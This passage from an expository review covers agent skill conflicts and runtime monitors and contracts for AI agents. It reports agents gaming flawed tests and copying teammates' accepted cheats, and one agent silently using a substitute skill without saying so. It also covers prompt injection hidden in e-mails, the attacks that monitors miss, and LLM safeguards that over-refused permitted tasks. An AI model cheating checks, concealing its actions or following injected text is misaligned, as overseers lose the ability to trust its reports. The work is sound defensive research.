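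An actual instruction giving one skill priority did less, although it should have settled the contradiction and left the other rules in force. The models followed 62–71% of the rules that could be satisfied together, not much more than the 60% they would have met by following one skill alone. Telling them to apply both skills raised this to 88–89% for the two strongest models, but only about a fifth of those outputs were completely correct. The best remedy was to have a more capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, merge the two skills into one file, after which all seven models followed 96–99% of those rules. A merged file has to be written for each pair of skills, like the extra code that call waiting and call forwarding need.

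Razmara and colleagues designed their skills to clash, whereas *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 312 pairs of published skills in 6,368 runs of Claude Code. The agent first sees only each skill's name and short description, then chooses which file to open. Adding a second skill for the same job reduced the use of the first by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for adding an unrelated skill.

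The agents completed their tasks as often as before, so a test of task completion would not have revealed a problem. In one run, the user's skill for saving a progress note prohibited any change to the project's version history. The agent opened a similar skill instead, recorded a change in that history and didn't mention which skill it had used. When one skill had replaced the other, the agent named the replacement in its final message only 0.9% of the time.

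Yan and colleagues estimate that nearly one in four skills installed in public projects is installed alongside another skill that does the same job. The damage was smaller than in the designed pairs, with agents meeting 5.6 percentage points fewer of the requirements that only the first skill contained. Larger collections may cause more trouble. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment by Song and Wei in which expanding a library of helpful skills to 202 lowered the success rate by 21 points, mostly because the agent chose the wrong skill or none.

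### A cheat that spreads through a team

Skills change an agent's behaviour through instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that other agents' past actions can also change it. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. Vaid told them not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running on the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, into teams with a shared record of everyone's latest code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. In these teams, 4% of agents who saw only honest work cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

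The teammate explains only part of the difference between 7% and 94%. The team's instructions also said that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 agents given that sentence cheated even when they worked alone. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. When the record contained none, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, along with 17% of gpt-5.6-terra agents and 9% of gpt-4.1 agents. A single accepted cheat raised these shares to 96%, 58% and 86% respectively.

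Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold in other settings, since Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Part of the effect came from the word "accepted". Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But a rejected cheat still showed agents a method that worked. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Warnings from honest teammates worked best if nobody had approved the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat was marked as accepted.

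Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network without labelling anything as accepted. The share of agents that cheated grew from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

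In most of these experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every problem had a test that honest code could not pass. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports a case where nobody planted a cheat. One of the agents proving theorems discovered how to get fraudulent proofs past the program that checked them. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

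The 7% rate that Vaid measured for agents working alone applies only when no agent can see a teammate's accepted cheat. Seeing one led 94% to cheat, but that situation had probability zero in the test. The density ratio between the team setting and the test is therefore infinite, and no calculation from the 7% could have predicted this result.

### Text as data and as command

The "#" key caused trouble on telephones because one signal had two meanings. A language model can receive a much wider range of signals, but they all arrive as text, and a passage can work as an instruction even if its author meant it as information. The worked examples in the skills were meant as illustrations and the shared record as a report on past work, but both acted partly as instructions. Vaid looked for a trace of this inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, by measuring how closely its internal activity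 resembled its activity after being told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (an agent working alone) to 1 (an agent with explicit permission to cheat), an accepted cheat in the record gave a score of 0.49.

Bell Canada solved its problem with the "#" key by requiring a longer press for one of the two meanings. Similar attempts to label text have had weak effects. When Vaid added a heading saying the record was for information only, the share of gpt-4.1 agents that cheated fell only from 86% to 80%. The line that gave one skill priority had little more effect.

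Once both skill files are loaded, their order matters, just as the order of the layers determined whether call waiting or call forwarding acted on Bob's busy line. Among the one-sided outputs, 77% followed the skill listed first on GPT-4.1, compared with 3% on Phi-4-mini. An engineer could predict the effect of each layer order from the switch's description, but the composition operator for two skills is the language model, and its rule has to be discovered by experiment, separately for each model.

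The comparison fails in a more important way for teams of agents. A telephone feature followed its own program whatever else was installed. When Bob's forwarding sent Alice's call to Carol, the forwarding code worked as it did in every other call, and the fault lay in the combination. In teams, Vaid's agents broke a rule in their own instructions that most of them followed when they worked alone. A description of such an agent based on its behaviour in isolation, like the ones telephone engineers used for their features, would therefore be wrong for the team.

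Conflicts between telephone features also didn't spread. Alice's misdirected call to Carol didn't misdirect anyone else's calls, so engineers could learn a great deal by examining features in pairs. In a network of agents, neighbours read one agent's violation as part of their input, and their own violations then reach other agents. A test of two agents can measure one step of this spread, but not how far it will go among 256 agents.

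## Contracts and monitors around AI components

An AI component's test results are a poor basis for a proof about the whole system, so engineers can leave the component out of the proof. They work out which of its outputs keep the rest of the system safe and use a monitor, a program that watches the component while it runs, to block all the others.

### A vision network on a taxiway

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how many degrees its heading is off. A controller uses these estimates to decide whether to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline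 and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

A proof about the whole system would need a description of the network, the camera and every kind of weather and light. In a 2018 white paper, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu suggested giving such a network a contract that related its outputs to its inputs, but they left open how this would establish the safety of the system. The 2023 method treats the controller and the aircraft's movement together as one component, M1. It computes the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding condition on the network's estimates under which M1 is safe, without analysing the network.

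In the simplest version, the aircraft's position is left, centre or right, and it points left, straight ahead or right. The network therefore has nine possible outputs. The method has five steps:

1. A model checker examines M1 with a network that is always right. It finds no violation, so any remaining danger comes from wrong estimates.
2. The checker then lets the network output anything at any time, and finds the runs in which the aircraft breaks a limit.
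3. It works backwards from each violation to the last estimate that could have prevented it, and forbids that estimate at that point.
4. It removes the aircraft's true position from the description, because the real system has only the estimates. If a sequence of estimates fits both a safe run and an unsafe one, the checker treats it as unsafe.
5. The sequences that remain form the assumption, which a monitor can check during taxiing.

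Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and the network wrongly reports that it is pointing left. The controller turns right. In the model, this takes the aircraft into the right-hand zone with its nose pointing right, and only a left turn can keep it within the limits. The monitor therefore accepts only the three outputs that make the controller turn left. One of these is correct, one is wrong about the position and one is wrong about the heading. The network can therefore satisfy the assumption without being accurate. The project's industrial partner has used rules of this kind to help write requirements for the network.

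Finer zones give the network more possible outputs:

| Possible outputs | States in M1 | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
| 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

The assumption stays small enough for a monitor, but increasing the number of outputs from 153 to 303 made the computation 28 times slower. The method suits a network that reports a position much better than a model that writes text.

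To find out how often the monitor would intervene, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images and put its error rates into a probabilistic model. With the monitor in place, the aircraft never broke a limit. However, the probability that the monitor aborts the run approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. With the paper's error rates, the monitor would abort at the second estimate in nearly 8% of runs. Aborting is a default resolution, and it works only if stopping does little harm, which may be true on an empty taxiway but not on a runway where another aircraft is about to land.

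The proof covers every possible network but only one model of the aircraft. The monitor infers the aircraft's position and heading from the commands that the estimates have produced, without a measurement of the true position. Each of its seven states represents one combination of position and heading. If wind or a wet surface moves the aircraft differently from the model, the monitor's state will be wrong, and it may accept an unsafe estimate.

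Păsăreanu and colleagues left systems with several networks, such as one for a camera and one for a laser scanner, to future work. The single assumption would have to be split into one per network in such systems. In *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System*, Pinto, Corso and Schmerling (2023) studied a similar aircraft system and listed probabilistic contracts among the tools engineers still needed for imperfect components.

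### A refund that exceeds the limit

A language model can produce far more outputs than TaxiNet, but an agent built on one affects the world mainly through tool calls, which have a fixed format. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor that checks each call before the tool runs. Its contracts combine simple tests that ordinary code can decide, such as "the agent calls the refund tool" or "the amount is at most 42", with words like "always", "until" and "eventually". Each contract has a guarantee about the agent's actions and an assumption about its environment, which includes users, tool results and other agents.

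At any moment a contract has one of three verdicts. ACTIVE means that neither the assumption nor the guarantee has been permanently broken. FAIL means that the agent has broken the guarantee and no later action can repair it. IDLE means that the environment has permanently broken the assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies.

In the main example, an approval must take place, no refund may come before it, and no refund may exceed $42. A session could go like this:

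1. The session starts. There has been no approval yet, but one may still come, so the verdict is ACTIVE.
2. The agent obtains the approval. The verdict is still ACTIVE.
3. The agent proposes a refund of $50. The verdict becomes FAIL before any money moves. The monitor rejects the call, removes it from the record and tells the agent why.
4. The agent proposes $40 instead, and the monitor lets the call through.

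The verdict in this example can never be IDLE, because the contract assumes nothing about the environment. If the contract assumed that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, the verdict would be IDLE whenever the service returned invalid data. The monitor could keep that data from reaching the agent, but it couldn't undo anything the service had already done.

Some guarantees can't fail during a session. "Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a liveness property, so the contract stays ACTIVE while the confirmation is missing. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent reminds the agent, and the verdict becomes FAIL if no confirmation follows.

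Before the contracts are used, ContrAgent also checks whether all of them could apply and hold in the same session. If not, it looks for the smallest sets that conflict. Like the telephone engineers' comparison of written requirements, this check can't find problems that arise from how the agents behave.

### How well ContrAgent worked

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. Company rules permit some of the tasks and forbid others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

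| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Both safeguards that relied on a language model's judgement refused many tasks they should have allowed, and the problem got worse as the number of rules grew. With the rules in the prompt, the agent completed 87% of permitted tasks that had one or two rules, but only 18% of those with ten or more.

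The test favoured ContrAgent in that SOPBench supplies its rules in a structured form, which the researchers translated into contracts, whereas most companies have their rules only in prose. ContrAgent also did worse on recorded runs, catching 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models and only 55% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute nearly all the misses to rules that the contracts didn't include. False alarms were rare, at under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models. The difference between 98% and 55% on the same model suggests that the result depends heavily on which tasks and rules a test includes.

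A second benchmark, AgentDojo, hides an attacker's instructions in e-mails and other texts that the agent reads. ContrAgent blocked calls whose target, such as the recipient of a payment, came from one of these texts and wasn't on a list of legitimate targets. In recorded runs of GPT-4o, this cut the attackers' success rate from 47.7% to 11.1% and disrupted only one legitimate task. But the list came from the benchmark's description of each task, and a company may not know every legitimate recipient in advance. Another version cut the rate to 0.79%, but the researchers had derived its contracts from the same attacks they tested it on.

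The monitor can also grade finished work. On a third benchmark, an agent running on Claude 3.7 attempted each task four times. Depending on the field, it reached the right result all four times in 25–60% of tasks, but never without breaking a rule. Nearly all the violations were of a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, a formality that counts as much as an unauthorised refund in a plain tally of violations. Without that rule, the agent completed 19–59% of tasks correctly and without breaking any others.

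Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose open-source monitor was the starting point for ContrAgent.

### Contracts that tolerate some violations

ContrAgent blocks every violation it recognises. This would be impractical for a rule such as "keep a professional tone", which an agent may break in one message and follow in the next. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, therefore separates hard rules, which an agent must never break, from soft ones, which it may break briefly. An agent meets its contract with parameters p, δ and k if two statements are true of sessions that start in a permitted state:

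- With probability at least p, the agent breaks no hard rule during the session.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it follows drops below 1 − δ, the share is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose there are ten soft rules, with p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. The agent may break one soft rule at a time. If it breaks two at once, it has three steps to get back to one. It must always recover in time in at least 95% of sessions, and it must break no hard rule in at least 95% of sessions.

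Bensalem and colleagues describe 1 − δ as a confidence level, but in the definition δ is only the tolerance for soft rules. A confidence level would indicate how well tests support the value of p, and none of the contract's three parameters does this.

Bhardwaj argues for recovery with a calculation. If an agent follows all the rules at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, it gets through 100 steps without a violation with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If it also repairs 95% of its violations in time, the probability that none goes unrepaired is at least

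1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95.

Unlike the first figure, the second counts a repaired violation as a success. This is reasonable for tone but not for hard rules, such as never paying the wrong person, where recovery doesn't help. To complete 95% of 100-step sessions without breaking a hard rule, an agent would have to comply at about 99.95% of steps.

Bhardwaj tested the method in 1,980 sessions with seven models, using 200 scenarios written for the test. The monitor detected between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts "miss entirely". Agents without a monitor have no way to detect violations, so this result doesn't show that contracts made the agents behave better. Compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%, and the low end is well below the 99% that Bhardwaj recommends where safety is critical. Successful recovery ranged from 17% to 100%, depending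 on the model, so it isn't safe to assume the 95% used in the calculation.

### Two agents with the same weaknesses

To combine two agents in a chain, Bhardwaj multiplies the probabilities that the first agent meets its contract, that the handoff is valid, and that the second agent meets its contract. This is justified only if, after a valid handoff, the second agent's success doesn't depend on how the first agent's work went. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested this assumption in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, which the first paper had not done. They ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored the results with ordinary code.

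When both agents ran on the same model, Mistral Small 24B, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. If two agents each fail on 20% of tasks and their failures overlap this much, they fail together on about 19% of tasks, compared with 4% if their failures were independent. Multiplying their success rates therefore underestimates how often a chain that needs both agents will succeed, but the overlap also makes the second agent a poor check on the first.

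Some of the overlap could come from bad work that the first agent passed on. But the overlap shrank significantly when the second agent ran on a different model, so shared weaknesses account for part of it. Whether that model came from the same company or another one made no significant difference.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also calculate a guarantee that doesn't assume independence. A tester measures how often each agent succeeds and how often groups of agents succeed on the same task, and a program finds the lowest success rate for the whole chain that fits these measurements. In one dataset on four agents, measurements of single agents and pairs guaranteed a success rate of only 25%. Adding measurements of every group of three raised it to 41%. A tester who has run all four together can count the successes directly, so the calculation is mainly useful for chains that nobody has run from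 end to end.

### Does an agent need three layers?

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single monitor, however good, is enough. They describe a care robot whose instructions are to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents and bring water if needed. Three layers check its work:

- The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It would reject a route that took the robot's cameras through a bathroom.
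- The operational layer uses the sensors to check whether the robot may act in the present conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor.
- The functional layer controls the movements. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm.

Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. The operational layer can assume that the plan contains only authorised rooms, and the functional layer can assume that the robot is in conditions it is certified for.

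The argument for three layers has three premises. The system must check the user's authority before the robot acts, because many physical actions can't be undone. It has no information about what is happening in Room 15 until the sensors report it. And it can't check a movement until the movement has begun. Bensalem and colleagues consider each way of merging two layers and conclude that the merged design either violates a premise or still contains three layers, with the boundaries hidden inside one component.

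The premises show that one check before the start can't cover everything, but not that a system needs three separately certified parts. A single program could check the authority first, then the sensors and then each movement. Bensalem and colleagues would call this a three-layer system with hidden boundaries, but by that definition no design could be an exception, and three layers are "required" only because of how they count layers. Auditors can still examine checks more easily if the boundaries are explicit, which is a good practical reason to recommend three separate parts.

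The choice of three layers also comes from the example. The proof assumes that an execution can go wrong physically, such as through a collision, even in suitable conditions. An agent that issues refunds takes no physical action, so the functional layer would serve little purpose. A research agent, on the other hand, may learn something relevant from every document it opens, so its information doesn't arrive in three stages. Bensalem and colleagues allow more than three layers but treat three as the minimum for any realistic deployment.

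Bensalem and colleagues see training a model to be safe as a complement to surrounding it with contracts. They doubt that training can replace certification, though they leave the question open. Because three checks in a row may be too slow, they limit the proposal to agents that have time to plan. They also concede that their architecture does not guarantee that the system will be useful, since a layer that blocked every action would count as safe.

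They would prefer guarantees that hold in every run, not just with some probability, where possible, but argue that the randomness of language models leaves such a guarantee "ill-defined" for a whole system. That goes too far, because the taxiway proof holds even for a network that produces random estimates, since the monitor blocks the dangerous ones, and ContrAgent stops a $50 refund however the model came to propose it. Their other reason, that sensors and surroundings are uncertain, is stronger, because the taxiway proof does fail if the aircraft doesn't move as the proof assumes.

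### A proof with every call

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, aim for a guarantee that holds even if the agent is malicious. With each tool call, the agent has to supply a formal proof that the contract will still hold, whatever the tool returns. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is difficult. The parties therefore don't need to trust the agent, but they still need to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what the tools do.

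In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated 7 or higher. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5 because the system records the first answer. It then finds a hotel rated 8 and books it for €900. Later, the agent receives an e-mail with instructions to send the passport to a different address. When it tries to do so, the Airlock rejects the call, although it cannot detect fraudulent e-mails.

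If the contract holds at the start and each accepted call is proved to preserve it, the contract holds throughout, by induction. Nobody has to set a limit for each payment or approve the agent's plan in advance. But if the description of the booking tool left out a fee, the agent could spend more than €2,000 even with a valid proof.

Ciliberto and colleagues develop the method for one agent under one contract. They propose reusable modules, such as one for payments, from which people can assemble new contracts, but this doesn't by itself show what several agents will do together. Budgets are easier to divide among agents than most requirements. *Agent Contracts* (2026) sets limits on an agent's resources and time, with conservation laws for the amounts it passes on to other agents. If an agent with €2,000 gives €1,200 to one helper and €800 to another, and monitors enforce both limits, the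 total can't exceed €2,000 whatever the helpers do. The quality of a trip can't be divided this way, because two helpers could each book the same family an excellent hotel for the same night, but in different cities.

### What the contracts leave open

A monitor of tool calls can check the amount of a refund but not whether the agent lied to the customer about it. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only made the agent give a false answer. In the rest, every value in the call was legitimate, though the call served the attacker. ContrAgent looks for matching values, so it can also lose track of an attacker's text if the model rewrites that text.

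A contract can include conditions that depend on meaning if a separate judge decides whether they are met. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) specifies a class of acceptable outcomes instead of an exact reply, so an agent could satisfy the contract by solving a problem, declining with an explanation or passing it to a person. A judge must still decide whether a given reply belongs to the class. In the travel contract, a fixed model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels, and both parties agree to accept its ratings as true. The proof then establishes only that the recorded rating is at least 7, which doesn't guarantee that the hotel is good.

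A contract also guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees to weaken gradually, so that a small violation of the assumption causes only a small loss of safety. This requires measuring the size of a violation, which is simple for speed or distance. Nobody has a suitable measure for language, where changing one letter can reverse an instruction, as when "do not pay" becomes "do now pay".

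Replacing the model affects some guarantees more than others. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, because its rules don't depend on the model, but the agent completed only 68% of permitted tasks, down from 90%. Guarantees that include a measured probability no longer hold after such a change. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit theirs to the model versions, task mix and agent arrangement they tested, and Bensalem and colleagues would measure every layer again. A company that changed its model every month, and each time repeated the 998-run test for a failure rate below 0.3%, would need almost 12,000 runs a year.

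Messages between agents may be the hardest case. ContrAgent treats other agents as part of the environment, and Xiao and colleagues leave combining several agents' contracts to future work. Bensalem and colleagues propose a user layer that checks a plan against one person's authority but guarantees nothing about what other agents write. They suggest a further layer that would trace each instruction back to an authorised person.

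Such a layer would catch forged instructions, but it wouldn't have stopped the cheating that spread through Vaid's teams of programming agents. The code the agents copied came from legitimate teammates and contained no instruction. The agents were supposed to submit code, so the submissions would have looked like ordinary tool calls to a monitor. A contract could forbid code written to suit a particular test, but the monitor would then need a reliable way to recognise such code.
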